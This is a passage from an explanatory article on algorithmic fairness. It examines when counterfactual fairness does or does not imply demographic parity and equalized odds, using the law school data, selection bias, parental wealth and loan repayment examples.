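Level 2 passes, but Level 3 fails. If the groups had the same distribution, an H this large would occur about 6 times in 10¹⁵. The failure comes mostly from the LSAT, whose error term has an H of 84.6, compared with 10.8 for GPA's error term.

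Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the simple benchmarks outperform the existing algorithms in fairness, accuracy and efficiency. On the law school data, both benchmarks are more accurate than Level 2, but Level 3 is more accurate than either benchmark, though less equal between groups.

Rosenblatt and Witter call the second row of the table Level 1, and Silva objects to this. Kusner and colleagues' Level 1 excludes every descendant of a protected attribute, while this regression uses two of them, GPA and the LSAT. It is the unaware baseline, which the 2017 paper presents as unfair, so its failure is not evidence against Level 1. Rosenblatt and Witter explain that they made the substitution because variables unaffected by the protected attributes hardly ever exist in practice.

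### What a pass leaves open

A p-value of 0.951 means that the average ranks give no sign of a difference, not that there is a 95 percent chance of parity. Rosenblatt and Witter treat the p-value as the probability that the groups have the same median, and so call it very likely that Level 2 satisfies parity.

The test also has what Rosenblatt and Witter call one-sided error. A large H is evidence that the distributions differ, but a small H doesn't show that they are the same. Suppose six students are ranked 1 to 6, with ranks 3 and 4 in one group and the rest in the other. Both groups have an average rank of 3.5, so H is zero, yet a school that admits the top two takes both from the second group.

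For the same reason, the test would not detect the gap between 13.2 and 7.9 percent in the single-test example, even with a larger sample. The posterior means in both groups are symmetric around zero, so their expected average ranks are equal. The Level 2 model can produce this kind of gap even if it is exactly right. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, and under the model's equation for the LSAT, a score is more informative about knowledge in a group with a higher average score. The estimates for that group will therefore spread out more.

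A later experiment suggests that the effect is small in practice. Generali Lince and colleagues reran Fair K on the Black and white students in the same survey and compared the two groups' predictions using the squared Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one group's predictions would have to move to match the other's. Unlike the Kruskal-Wallis test, this measure captures differences in spread. With knowledge estimated by the Level 2 method, Fair K's squared distance was 0.15 percent of an ordinary regression's, so its unsquared distance was about 4 percent of the regression's.

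The result depended heavily on the method used to estimate the hidden cause. Generali Lince and colleagues also tried a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few hidden numbers from which it can reconstruct the record. A predictor based on those numbers kept 69 percent of the ordinary regression's gap. Its error was only 0.3 percent higher than the regression's, compared with 9 percent higher for the Level 2 estimate. This is probably because the hidden numbers carried information about race as well as ability.

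Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, had warned of this. When a model doesn't match the data, the inferred background can depend on the protected attribute, and they note that Kusner and colleagues' method does nothing to keep that dependence small. The Level 2 equations offer some protection because their race and sex terms can account for any difference in average results, but they would do so whatever the cause. If some groups had learned more because they went to better schools, the difference would be treated as an effect of race on test scores, and the groups' estimated knowledge would still be equal. Level 2's pass is therefore weak evidence that knowledge has the same distribution in each group.

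### What the Level 3 failure means

Level 3 has no posterior to average over, so its unequal predictions must have another cause. A least-squares regression makes the error terms uncorrelated with race and sex, but it doesn't make them independent. Suppose four students in one group have error terms of −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four in another have 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both groups average zero, as the regression ensures, but a school that admitted everyone with a positive error term would take three quarters of the first group and only one quarter of the second, which is far from parity. Upper limits on grades and test scores can skew the error terms in this way, because results in the highest-scoring groups pile up near the limit.

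Rosenblatt and Witter say that Level 3 "ostensibly satisfies counterfactual fairness" but that its hidden variables are not independent of the protected attributes. They count both Level 2 and Level 3 as exactly counterfactually fair because each predicts only from hidden variables, which don't change when race is changed.

Silva replies that such statements are meaningless if the causal model is wrong, because the model, not the definition, is then at fault for the unequal rates. He adds that the 2017 paper measured fairness on data simulated from a fitted model, so the assumptions hold by construction. Silva also can't tell what Rosenblatt and Witter's version of Level 3 does, and he rejects their description of Level 3 as a compromise between Levels 1 and 2 because it makes the strongest assumptions of the three.

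Silva is right on the logic, because unequal rates count against counterfactual fairness only if ignorability holds. Level 3 assumes outright that its error terms are independent of race and sex, and the test rejects that assumption for these students. Rosenblatt and Witter's diagnosis is much the same, that the hidden variables fail the independence requirement. The 2017 appendix anticipates such a test, noting that data can falsify the prediction of demographic parity when the background variables can be calculated exactly.

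The reply is less helpful to a law school that uses Fair Add, because its applicants receive scores from the fitted model even if that model is wrong. The school can at least compare the error terms across groups before it issues scores, which requires no counterfactual assumptions. If the error terms differ between groups, the school would know to revise the model.

### Rankings within a group

Rosenblatt and Witter also picked 40 Black men at random from the data and plotted how the order of their predicted grades changed from one algorithm to the next. The full regression and the two benchmarks ranked the men in the same order. The other three algorithms' rankings were very different from that order and from each other. Rosenblatt and Witter found it surprising that Level 2 and the benchmarks could all satisfy demographic parity and yet rank individuals so differently. They propose that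 a fair algorithm should keep the order that the unfair predictions give within each group, partly because people are more likely to trust an algorithm whose rankings are stable.

In an appendix to the 2024 note, Silva answers that the plot had to come out this way. The benchmarks rescale the full regression's predictions within each group, which can't change the order of students within a group. The other algorithms use different parts of the information about each student. Grades and test scores predict first-year results only weakly, so it would be surprising if predictors that use different information ordered the students in nearly the same way.

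Silva supported this with a second experiment that did not involve counterfactual fairness. It applied Listing 2 once to the full regression's predictions and once to the students' true first-year averages. Among samples of 40 Black students, the two orders agreed only weakly. The order that Rosenblatt and Witter want to preserve therefore poorly predicts how the students went on to perform, and Silva sees no reason to treat it as the standard for a fair ranking.

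What surprised them also has a simpler explanation, because group rates don't depend on which members receive which prediction. A school could shuffle the predictions among the 40 men at random without changing their admission rate.

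## Law school applicants: when the data are a selected sample

The law school survey leaves out everyone who dropped out of college, never took the LSAT or chose another career. If sex influences any of those steps, the women and men in the survey can differ in background even if women and men in general do not. Fawkes and colleagues argue that most data in fairness research are selected in some similar way, and that counterfactual fairness then need not imply demographic parity.

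The example first assumes that ignorability holds exactly for sex at birth in a whole country, a condition that favours parity. It then narrows to people who apply to law school, a wider group than the admitted students in the survey.

Ignorability among applicants is a much stronger assumption. It requires that the men who applied, had they been born female, would as a group look exactly like the women who did apply. All of them would have finished college and taken the LSAT, with the same spread of results. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of the 1950s, when many women had little access to higher education and most men at college would probably not have gone there had they been women. A model that assumes ignorability would still give each of these men a counterfactual GPA.

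### A fair predictor with unequal rates

Suppose U is 1 for people with a strong aptitude for law and 0 for everyone else, and half of each sex has U = 1. Every man applies to law school. Every woman with a strong aptitude applies too, but only half of the other women do.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Population, U = 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Population, U = 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants, U = 1 | 100 | 100 |
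| Applicants, U = 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Share of applicants with U = 1 | 50% | 67% |

A school that predicts success for exactly the applicants with U = 1 is counterfactually fair, because nobody's U depends on their sex. Each of the 150 women who applied would have received the same prediction if she had been a man. Yet the school predicts success for 50 percent of the men and 67 percent of the women. The rates would be equal in the whole population, so this 17-point gap comes entirely from selection.

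If U is also the outcome the school wants to predict, the predictor is perfect, so it satisfies equalized odds and calibration but not demographic parity.

Having fewer female applicants does not by itself cause the gap. If half of the women at each aptitude level applied, there would be 100 female applicants, 50 of them with U = 1, and the rates would match.

### When ignorability survives selection

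Selection can link two things that are otherwise unrelated. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) gives the example of a car that starts only if its battery is charged and its starter works. Among all cars, the two faults are independent. But a mechanic sees only cars that failed to start, so if the battery is fine, the starter must be broken. Similarly, sex and aptitude both affect who applies to law school, so among applicants, being a woman is evidence of strong aptitude.

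A randomised trial avoids this problem because patients enrol first and the researchers assign treatment afterwards. With sex, the order is reversed. (Even the trial's results may not hold outside the group that enrolled, as *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) points out.)

Proposition 3 of Fawkes and colleagues gives the exact condition for ignorability to hold in the sample. Let p<sub>a</sub> be the share of group a that enters the data. For members of group a with features x, let q(x) be their chance of entering the data, and r(x) the chance they would have had in group a′. The condition is that, for every pair of groups and all features x that occur in group a,

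q(x) / p<sub>a</sub> = r(x) / p<sub>a′</sub>.

Selection may favour one group, but a change of group must multiply everyone's chance of entering the data by the same factor.

The proof applies Bayes' rule to the people in each group who would have certain features if A were set to a given value. Their share of the group's selected members equals their share of the whole group times the ratio of their chance of selection to the group's average chance. Ignorability in the population makes their share of the whole group the same in both groups, so their shares of the selected members match only if the ratios match too.

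In the law school example, suppose that an applicant's features reveal U. The left side is then 1/1 = 1 for every man. A man with U = 1 would still have been certain to apply as a woman, but women's average chance of applying is 0.75, so the right side is 1/0.75 = 1.33. For a man with U = 0, the right side is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. If half of the women applied whatever their aptitude, the right side would also be 1 for every man.

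Fawkes and colleagues list three ways to defend ignorability in a sample. There may be no selection, as in a census. Selection may be unrelated to sex or to the features people would have, as in a random sample. Or the effects of sex and of those features on selection may balance exactly, which violates faithfulness. Law school applicants aren't a census or a random sample, because the decision to apply depends on GPA and LSAT scores. Only the third defense remains, and Fawkes and colleagues see no reason to expect an exact balance.

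Policies can sometimes create such a balance on purpose. Suppose a college admitted the top tenth of each sex, and each person would have the same rank within their group if their sex were different. The same people would then get in either way, and ignorability would hold among those admitted. But law school applicants decide for themselves whether to apply, and no such rule governs their choices.

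Faithfulness is difficult to use here because the graph contains both a person's actual features and the features they would have had, and for members of group a, X(a) is simply X. Deterministic links like this can make two variables independent even though the graph suggests they are related. *Data Quality in Causal Machine Learning with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (Fawkes, 2025) resolves this difficulty with an example. Let A and U be fair coin flips, let X be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and let only people with X = 1 enter the data. A and U are independent before selection, but in the data everyone from group 0 has U = 1 and everyone from group 1 has U = 0. One such example is enough to show that ignorability fails in almost all discrete models with this graph.

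The example also produces the largest possible gap between the groups, because a predictor equal to U gives a positive prediction to everyone from group 0 and to nobody from group 1. No prediction would change if the person's group did, even though group alone appears to determine the predictions.

### Fair in truth and fair according to the model

Fawkes and colleagues criticise models in which the background variables are independent of one another and the protected attribute shares no causes with other variables. They found that almost all published work on counterfactuals in fairness assumed models of this kind. By their Proposition 2, such a model can both fit the sample and have the right counterfactuals if and only if ignorability holds in the sample. These models always imply ignorability, so they can't reproduce counterfactuals that violate it. If ignorability holds, it is easy to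 construct a suitable model by treating a person's background variables as the features they would have in each group, and letting A determine which features they actually have.

Proposition 6, discussed with the red cars, guarantees parity in the sample for predictors that are fair according to a fitted model of this kind, even if that model is wrong. Corollary 7 concerns predictors that are fair according to the true model. All of them satisfy parity in the sample if and only if ignorability holds there. When ignorability fails, some fair predictors may still satisfy parity, such as one that rejects every applicant.

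Proving the "only if" part requires just one counterfactually fair predictor with unequal rates. If ignorability fails in the sample, then for some group a, the features X(a) are distributed differently among the selected members of the two groups. A predictor that outputs one of these features is counterfactually fair because it is a function of the background variables, but its rates differ between the groups.

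Fawkes and colleagues' proof uses a predictor that takes only a person's actual features and group, and outputs a random draw from the posterior distribution of X(a). This works if the features and group determine X(a), as they do when X = A + U. Otherwise, the draw always equals X(a) for members of group a but might not have if they had belonged to the other group, so the predictor isn't fair. In the extreme case, a person's features in one group carry no information about their features in the other, so the only fair predictors based on features and group treat everyone alike, and parity holds however the sample is selected. Corollary 7 therefore needs an extra condition unless predictors can use the background variables directly.

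### The applicant with a disability

Fawkes and colleagues describe a case where they think a model that assumes ignorability would treat people unfairly. Suppose a disability halves the average time a person can study each day. Someone who nevertheless finishes college, takes the LSAT and does well enough to apply to law school is probably exceptional, and would have had outstanding results without the disability. But in a model with independent background variables, the counterfactual results of such applicants look like those of average applicants without the disability, so a predictor that is fair according to this model treats them as average.

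Silva is puzzled by this, because counterfactual fairness seems to do the opposite. Let X<sub>d</sub> be the GPA a person would have with the disability and X<sub>n</sub> the GPA they would have without it. Suppose the predictor is a weighted sum of the two, with positive weights. Silva adds a monotonicity assumption, that the disability never raises anyone's GPA, so X<sub>n</sub> ≥ X<sub>d</sub> for everyone. Now compare two applicants with the same actual GPA, x:

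- The applicant with the disability has X<sub>d</sub> = x and X<sub>n</sub> of at least x.
- The applicant without it has X<sub>n</sub> = x and X<sub>d</sub> of at most x.

The first applicant does at least as well on both parts of the sum, so gets at least as high a prediction.

Both arguments are correct, because they make different comparisons. Suppose ability runs from 1 to 6, and each level is equally common among people with and without the disability. A person's score equals their ability, minus 2 if they have the disability, and everyone who scores 3 or more applies. The applicants without the disability then have scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6. The applicants with the disability have abilities of 5 and 6, so their scores are 3 and 4.

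| Applicants | Actual score | True score without the disability | Score without it in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the disability | 3 | 5 | 3 or 4 |
| With the disability | 4 | 6 | 5 or 6 |
| Without the disability | 3, 4, 5 or 6 | the same | the same |

The last column comes from a model that assumes ignorability and keeps people in the same order. The counterfactual scores it gives applicants with the disability have to follow the same distribution as the actual scores of applicants without it. Their average counterfactual score is therefore 4.5, while the true average is 5.5.

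Suppose a school admits everyone who would have scored at least 5 without the disability. If it uses the true scores, it admits all the applicants with the disability and half of the others. This rule is counterfactually fair but violates demographic parity. If it uses the fitted model, it admits half of each group. As Silva's argument implies, it now admits an applicant with the disability who scored 4 and refuses an applicant without it who has the same score. But it is also unfair in the way Fawkes and colleagues describe, because it refuses the applicant with the disability who scored 3 and would have scored 5 without it.

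Silva's answer therefore defends the definition but not the fitted models. To treat the last applicant correctly, the school would need to know that the disability lowers scores by 2 points, and it can't learn this from the applicants' scores. The two groups' average scores differ by only 1 point because selection hides half of the effect.

Silva accepts that selection bias is extremely important and recommends the 2022 paper on it. Silva adds that the paper could have gone further, since selection often changes between a model's training and its use. Silva also regards ignorability in the published examples as a simplification for papers introducing new ideas, not as part of counterfactual fairness.

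Silva thinks a better criticism of counterfactual fairness is that the disability will still make studying harder after admission. An applicant admitted based on what they could have done without the disability may be less likely to graduate, and might do better on a less demanding course. Silva replies that institutions could bear more of the burden of failure, for instance by making it easier to transfer between courses, instead of refusing such applicants for their own good.

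### A test with census figures

Selection usually hides the facts needed to check ignorability, but population figures can sometimes rule it out. If Proposition 3 holds, a woman's chance of entering the data is the chance she would have had as a man, multiplied by the ratio of women's average chance to men's. No chance exceeds 1, so no woman's chance can exceed the ratio. Corollary 5 states this bound in terms of group shares. Let d<sub>a</sub> be group a's share of the data and m<sub>a</sub> its share of the whole population. As before, q(x) is the chance that a member of group a with features x enters the data. Then

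q(x) ≤ ( d<sub>a</sub> / d<sub>a′</sub> ) · ( m<sub>a′</sub> / m<sub>a</sub> ).

In this section's first example, women apply 0.75 times as often as men. Women with a strong aptitude apply with probability 1, which is more than 0.75, so ignorability fails.

Fawkes and colleagues calculated the bound for women in three datasets that fairness researchers often use. Adult has records on 48,842 people from a 1994 American census database and is usually used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit has records on 1,000 bank customers who applied for loans.

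| Dataset | Women in the data | Women in the population | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 33% | 50.9% | 0.475 |
| Law school | 43.8% | 49.7% | 0.753 |
| German Credit | 31% | 51.6% | 0.421 |

(The law school shares that Fawkes lists in the thesis actually give 0.789.)

Adult violates the bound. Its compilers kept everyone in the census database who met certain conditions, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman who met them was therefore included with probability 1, which exceeds the bound of 0.475. So no model with independent background variables has the right counterfactuals for Adult, whatever the true model is. This argument treats the database as the wider population and assumes that it has the same proportion of women as the country.

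For the other two datasets, the bound gives only a threshold. Among the law students, ignorability would fail if any type of woman had more than a 75 percent chance of entering the data, but the data don't show whether any did. Fawkes and colleagues warn that failing to find a clear violation is not good evidence that ignorability holds.

The result for Adult also matters for path-specific counterfactual fairness, because the standard methods for estimating effects along separate causal paths assume independent background variables too. Fawkes and colleagues note that experiments on Adult by Chiappa and by Nabi and Shpitser therefore don't meet the conditions that guarantee their estimates.

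### Models for a selected sample

Fawkes and colleagues consider two other interpretations that might make the counterfactuals from a model with independent background variables useful. The model might describe only people who would have entered the data under either sex. But nobody can identify these people, just as nobody running a long drug trial can tell which patients would have survived in both arms. Alternatively, the model might describe a change of sex at the moment of application. But GPA and LSAT scores are already settled by then, so the model shouldn't change them, and it does.

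Fawkes later said that the 2022 paper's main limitation was that it did not specify the intervention. In hiring, for example, correcting for the effects of gender since birth may be very different from correcting for its effects during the hiring process. If the aim were only to correct for effects during hiring, we could no longer safely assume that almost every trait is a consequence of the protected attribute.

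Chen and colleagues offer a way to keep the birth-to-application counterfactual. They show how to turn a causal model that includes a selection step into an ordinary causal model of the selected people. In the new model, selection appears as a dependence between background variables, drawn as a two-headed arrow, the same symbol used for a hidden common cause. The law school graph would then have a two-headed arrow between sex and grades as well as the usual arrow from sex to grades.

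Chen and colleagues caution against using such a model to intervene on a cause of selection, and sex is one here. Changing everyone's sex and then seeing who applies gives a different group from taking the actual applicants and then changing their sex, because the second group may include people who would not have applied. They prefer to avoid the second procedure because it turns a question about interventions into one about counterfactuals. But counterfactual fairness already asks a counterfactual question about a person whose features and group are known, so the second procedure is the right one for this purpose.

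They suggest fairness analysis as an application. But the applicants' data alone aren't enough to determine how much of a difference in grades comes from each arrow in the causal graph. Fawkes and colleagues had also concluded that a modeller has to add assumptions or data about the wider population, and that any arbitrary choice would be contentious because it affects who gets a favourable prediction. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering a population's average causal effect from selected data. Counterfactual fairness needs more than an average, because it compares two versions of each person.

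Selection also limits what we can infer about the population from group rates in a sample. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that calibration carries over between the sample and the population if selection is independent of group among people with the same score, and also among people with the same score and outcome. A sample of law school applicants would fail this condition if sex affected who applied among equally promising people. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), by Fawkes and colleagues, examined how far selection and two other data problems could distort group metrics, using three types of classifier on 14 datasets. Demographic parity was the most robust, and metrics that compare how often predictions turn out to be correct were the most fragile.

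## Family wealth: when a permitted input differs between groups

A counterfactually fair predictor can produce different rates for different groups even when nobody is missing from the data. It may use anything that the protected attribute doesn't affect, and some of those things are more common in one group than in another, even across a whole country.

Suppose 100 people from each of two racial groups apply for a loan, and the lender approves exactly the applicants whose parents are wealthy.

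| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy parents (approved) | 60 | 30 |
| Other parents (refused) | 40 | 70 |

We assume for now that applicants' race has no effect on their parents' wealth. Parental wealth is then a non-descendant of race, so the lender is counterfactually fair by Lemma 1: every applicant would have received the same decision had they belonged to the other group. But the lender approves 60 percent of group 1 and 30 percent of group 0, and the whole gap comes from the groups' different backgrounds.

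Ignorability is unusually easy to check here because parental wealth is the same under every setting of A. The condition therefore requires only that parental wealth be independent of race, and the counts in the table are enough to reject that. Ignorability usually involves features that people would have had in another group, which nobody can observe.

Giving parental wealth less weight would shrink the gap but not close it. Suppose the lender approves a share r<sub>1</sub> of the applicants with wealthy parents and a share r<sub>0</sub> of the rest. Counterfactual fairness requires the same two shares in both groups, so the gap in approval rates is

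(0.6r<sub>1</sub> + 0.4r<sub>0</sub>) − (0.3r<sub>1</sub> + 0.7r<sub>0</sub>) = 0.3(r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>0</sub>),

which is zero only if r<sub>1</sub> = r<sub>0</sub>. A lender that knows only race and parental wealth can therefore meet both criteria only by giving every applicant the same chance.

Silva regards counterfactual fairness as a limit on the information a prediction may use, and does not object to adding other requirements when an institution turns predictions into decisions. A college could predict graduation from permitted information and then set a minimum intake of students from a particular background. If the lender reserved some loans for group 0, its predictions would still be counterfactually fair, but its approvals would not, because some approved applicants would have been rejected had their race been different.

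### Three explanations for the same table

The counts don't show whether race affects parental wealth. At least three causal graphs fit the counts, and each has an arrow from parental wealth to the lender's decision.

Parental wealth might affect group membership (wealth → group). This makes little sense for race, but it could hold for a disability that is more common among people who grew up poor.

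Something further back might instead affect both wealth and group (wealth ← history → group). Mitchell and colleagues draw a graph of this kind for hiring, in which a complex historical process produces a person's race and their socioeconomic status at birth. For example, suppose a past law let the families of 80 percent of group 1 buy houses, but those of only 20 percent of group 0. Today, 70 percent of the families that could buy are wealthy, compared with 20 percent of the others. The share with wealthy parents is then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 percent in group 1 and 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30 percent in group 0. Changing an applicant's race in this model doesn't change the family's history, so the parents' wealth stays the same.

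Finally, group membership might affect parental wealth (group → wealth). If nothing else connects the two, at least 30 of every 100 applicants would have received the opposite decision had they belonged to the other group, so the lender is not counterfactually fair. Its approval rates are still 60 and 30 percent.

Silva also uses three graphs to show that counterfactual fairness doesn't imply demographic parity. Parity is guaranteed only in the graph where the prediction depends on an error term unconnected to A. One of the other two graphs includes "pre-treatment" variables, whose values are settled before A's. Parental wealth is such a variable in the first two explanations above.

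A back-door path leads from race back to a common cause and then forward to the decision. Mitchell and colleagues explain that causal definitions of fairness permit these paths because they are not effects of race, even though they add to the association between race and the decision. Researchers who study health disparities, however, do count these paths.

People disagree about whether a lender should be answerable for such a gap. The spurious effect is the part of a gap that comes from correlated backgrounds. *FairPFN* (2025), which presents a machine-learning model for causal fairness, describes this effect as legally admissible. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) sets out a stricter criterion, Plečko and Bareinboim's "causal statistical parity", which requires the direct, indirect and spurious effects all to be zero. With either of the first two graphs,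 the lender fails this criterion only because the spurious effect is not zero.

### Protecting the causes of race

Allowing a predictor to use the causes of A can have absurd results. If only the applicant's own race is protected, a lender could refuse everyone whose mother is Black and still be counterfactually fair, because an applicant's race doesn't affect the mother's. Kusner and colleagues therefore advise that the list of protected attributes should "typically" include the causes of everything on it, a property called ancestral closure.

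Fawkes and colleagues read a broader version of this as an explicit requirement of counterfactual fairness. A protected attribute cannot have an observed cause outside the list or share a hidden cause with another variable. If the background variables are also independent of one another, ignorability holds, and demographic parity follows. This reading rules out the first two explanations of the table. In a model that meets the requirement, the counts can only result from an effect of race on parental wealth, which makes the lender unfair.

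Silva replies that closure was never a requirement, and takes responsibility for the confusing wording of the paragraph in the 2017 paper, which followed a discussion with reviewers at the conference where the paper was first submitted. The paragraph's heading, "Ancestral closure of protected attributes", should have stated that counterfactual fairness allows a predictor to use ancestors of A. The definition takes the list of protected attributes as given. After seeing the causal graph, a modeller may add some ancestors, other variables or nothing to that list. Silva considers this a value judgement that no automated procedure should make.

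The choice of list changes the verdict on the lender, while its approval rates stay at 60 and 30 percent throughout:

| Causal graph | Protected attributes | Is the lender counterfactually fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth affects group | Group | Yes |
| Wealth affects group | Group and parental wealth | No |
| History affects group and wealth | Group | Yes |
| History affects group and wealth | Group and family history | No |
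| Group affects wealth | Group | No |

Protecting parental wealth as well as group can restore the link between the criteria, but it does so by forbidding the lender to use the input that caused the gap. If the background variables are independent of both attributes, a counterfactually fair lender has to approve the same share of applicants in each of the four combinations of group and wealth, so its approval rates are also the same in the two groups.

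Silva is right about the wording of the 2017 paper. Kusner and colleagues begin the paragraph by acknowledging that the definition allows a predictor to use an unprotected cause of A, and they write "typically" rather than "always". But they do treat unprotected common causes as the exception. In a passage on conflicts between group criteria, they assume that the protected attribute and the outcome have no common cause, "as expected for demographic attributes". If parental wealth affects repayment and shares a cause with race, that expectation is wrong.

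There are also good reasons not to require closure. If years of work underground sometimes cause a disability, protecting every cause of disability would stop a mining company from considering experience when it hires. Closure may also be impossible. The protected attributes in Kusner and colleagues' definition are observed variables, so a modeller can't add an unrecorded family history, and the gap it produces would remain.

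Fawkes and colleagues showed that counterfactual fairness does not guarantee demographic parity. Dropping the closure requirement does not weaken this result, because parity can then fail even in a complete census, where there is no selection.

### Why sex is closer to a randomised trial than race

A baby's sex is close to random, so Fawkes and colleagues accept ignorability for sex at birth in a whole country, at least approximately. Wealthy families have about as many daughters as sons. A lender that approved people by parental wealth would therefore approve women and men at about the same rate, provided that who applies doesn't depend on sex.

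Children usually share their parents' race and are born into their parents' circumstances, which are likely to affect almost every outcome that researchers measure later in life. This is why Fawkes and colleagues call it far-fetched to compare race with random assignment in a trial.

Protecting the parents' race as well only moves the problem back a generation, because the parents were also born into families whose circumstances were correlated with race. Fawkes and colleagues ask when, if ever, a modeller could be satisfied that the list of protected attributes is complete.

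They connect this difficulty to the question of what race is. On an essentialist view, which they describe as largely unpopular in the social sciences but often implicit in causal studies, race is separate from a person's family circumstances. Parental wealth is then a permitted input that is merely correlated with race, so the lender is counterfactually fair and ignorability fails.

Constructivists regard racial categories as a social reality inseparable from historical differences in resources and opportunities. If they are right, a counterfactual change of race might have to change the family's wealth too, in which case the lender would be unfair. But Fawkes and colleagues think it is then unclear how to interpret the counterfactual, or whether the causal approach makes sense for race at all.

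### Equal rates at each level of ability

Ability can produce the same kind of gap as wealth, and it is harder to measure. In the model of Generali Lince and colleagues, as mentioned with the red cars, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people with the same ability. This follows from how they construct a student's counterfactual prediction:

1. Recover the student's ability, v, from the student's features and group.
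2. Change the group to a′, and draw new features at random from those of students in a′ with ability v.
3. Compute the prediction from the new features and group.

The resulting prediction has the same distribution as the actual predictions for students in a′ with ability v. The procedure also draws new features for the student's own group, a, so the prediction for that group has the same distribution as the actual predictions for students in a with ability v. Counterfactual fairness requires these two distributions to match, which is parity between the groups at that level of ability. A counterfactual that kept the student's actual luck would be a stricter test.

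Now suppose a school uses such a predictor to admit students. Let V be ability as the school measures it, and r(v) the share of applicants at level v whom it admits, which is the same in every group. The overall rate in group a is the average of these shares over the group's abilities:

P( Ŷ = 1 | A = a ) = Σ<sub>v</sub> r(v) · P( V = v | A = a ).

The gap between the groups is therefore

Σ<sub>v</sub> r(v) · [ P( V = v | A = 1 ) − P( V = v | A = 0 ) ].

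If measured ability has the same distribution in both groups, as Generali Lince and colleagues assume in their model, every bracket is zero and overall parity holds. Suppose instead that 60 percent of group 1 and 30 percent of group 0 have high measured ability, and that the school admits 80 percent of high-ability applicants and 30 percent of the rest. It then admits 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 percent of group 1 and 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45 percent of group 0.

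With two levels of ability, the gap disappears only if the school admits the same share of applicants at each level. With more levels, the differences could cancel by coincidence, but whenever the groups' ability distributions differ, at least one admission cut-off gives unequal rates. The lender is the extreme case because it approves everyone at one level of parental wealth and no one at the other.

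A measure of ability can differ between groups even when ability itself doesn't. On the law school data, Generali Lince and colleagues estimated ability with a variational autoencoder, the neural network they also used with Fair K, and then corrected the predictions of an ordinary regression. The correction ranks each student's prediction among those for students of the same race and similar estimated ability, then replaces it with the average of the two races' predictions at that rank, weighted by group size. The corrected predictions kept 72 percent of the regression's gap between Black and white students, measured by squared Wasserstein distance. By this estimate of ability, the uncorrected regression was already almost counterfactually fair, so the correction had little to change.

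They then retrained the network with a penalty for differences between the races' distributions of estimated ability. With the new estimates, the correction left only 1 percent of the gap, but the error rose from 0.3 percent to 2.7 percent above the regression's. On data about crime in American communities, the remaining gap fell from 15 percent to 0.1 percent, and the extra error rose from 11 percent to 32 percent.

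Generali Lince and colleagues attribute the original gaps to leakage, meaning that the estimate of ability contained information about race. In simulations where they knew the true ability, adding random noise to the measure made predictions only slightly less fair. Adding a feature that depended on group reduced fairness more and moved the predictions back towards those of the biased regression.

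Leakage is the right explanation if ability is independent of race, as their model assumes. If the groups differ in what the school wants to measure, the penalty removes that difference, much as the race terms in the Level 2 model would.

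## Loan repayment: equal approval rates with unequal error rates

In the Red Car example, race had no effect on accidents, and the fair prediction satisfied both demographic parity and equalized odds. If the protected attribute does affect the outcome, counterfactual fairness and ignorability still imply demographic parity, but equalized odds fails for almost any useful prediction.

Let U be an applicant's business skill, which takes every value between 0 and 1 with equal probability in both groups. Members of group 1 repay a loan if U is above 0.3. Customers discriminate against group 0, so its members need more skill to succeed and repay only if U is above 0.5. A lender that can observe U approves everyone above 0.4. Of every 100 applicants in each group:

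| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 60 | 50 |
| Approved, would default | 0 | 10 |
| Refused, would repay | 10 | 0 |
| Refused, would default | 30 | 40 |

The lender is counterfactually fair because group does not affect U. It approves 60 percent of each group, but its error rates differ. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 60 of the 70 in group 1 (86 percent) and all 50 in group 0. Among those who would default, it approves none of the 30 in group 1 and 10 of the 50 in group 0 (20 percent). It also fails calibration, since 100 percent of approved applicants in group 1 repay, compared with 83 percent in group 0.

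All of the lender's mistakes concern people with U between 0.3 and 0.5, who would repay as members of group 1 and default as members of group 0. Counterfactual fairness requires the same decision in both cases, so the decision is wrong in one of them. Moving the cut-off within this range changes only which group the mistakes fall on:

| Cut-off | Approved in each group | Group 1, refused but would repay | Group 0, approved but would default |
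|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.3, the lender approves everyone who would repay, so it satisfies equality of opportunity as well as demographic parity. With a cut-off of 0.5, it approves no one who would default, so the false positive rates match instead. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) notes that either half of equalized odds can hold alongside demographic parity when base rates differ. Here, the only cut-offs that achieve both halves are those that approve everyone or no one.

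### Why the two group criteria conflict

Let p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>0</sub> be the shares of the two groups that would repay. If equalized odds holds, the lender approves the same share t of the people who would repay in each group, and the same share f of the people who would default. Its approval rate in group a is then

p<sub>a</sub>t + (1 − p<sub>a</sub>)f,

and the gap between the groups is

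(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)(t − f).

Demographic parity requires this product to be zero. If the base rates differ, t must equal f, so people who would repay and people who would default are equally likely to get a loan. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give this proof in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, and Mitchell and colleagues credit the result to earlier work by Barocas and colleagues.

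In the example, the base rates are 70 and 50 percent. A lender that approves 60 percent of each group and satisfies equalized odds has to approve 60 percent of the people who would repay and 60 percent of those who would default, which it could do by drawing lots.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a bank that selects mortgage applications for closer examination. Of its 6,000 experienced workers, 33 percent would repay on time, compared with 10 percent of its 2,000 young workers. They consider three classifiers, with these rates for experienced and young workers respectively:

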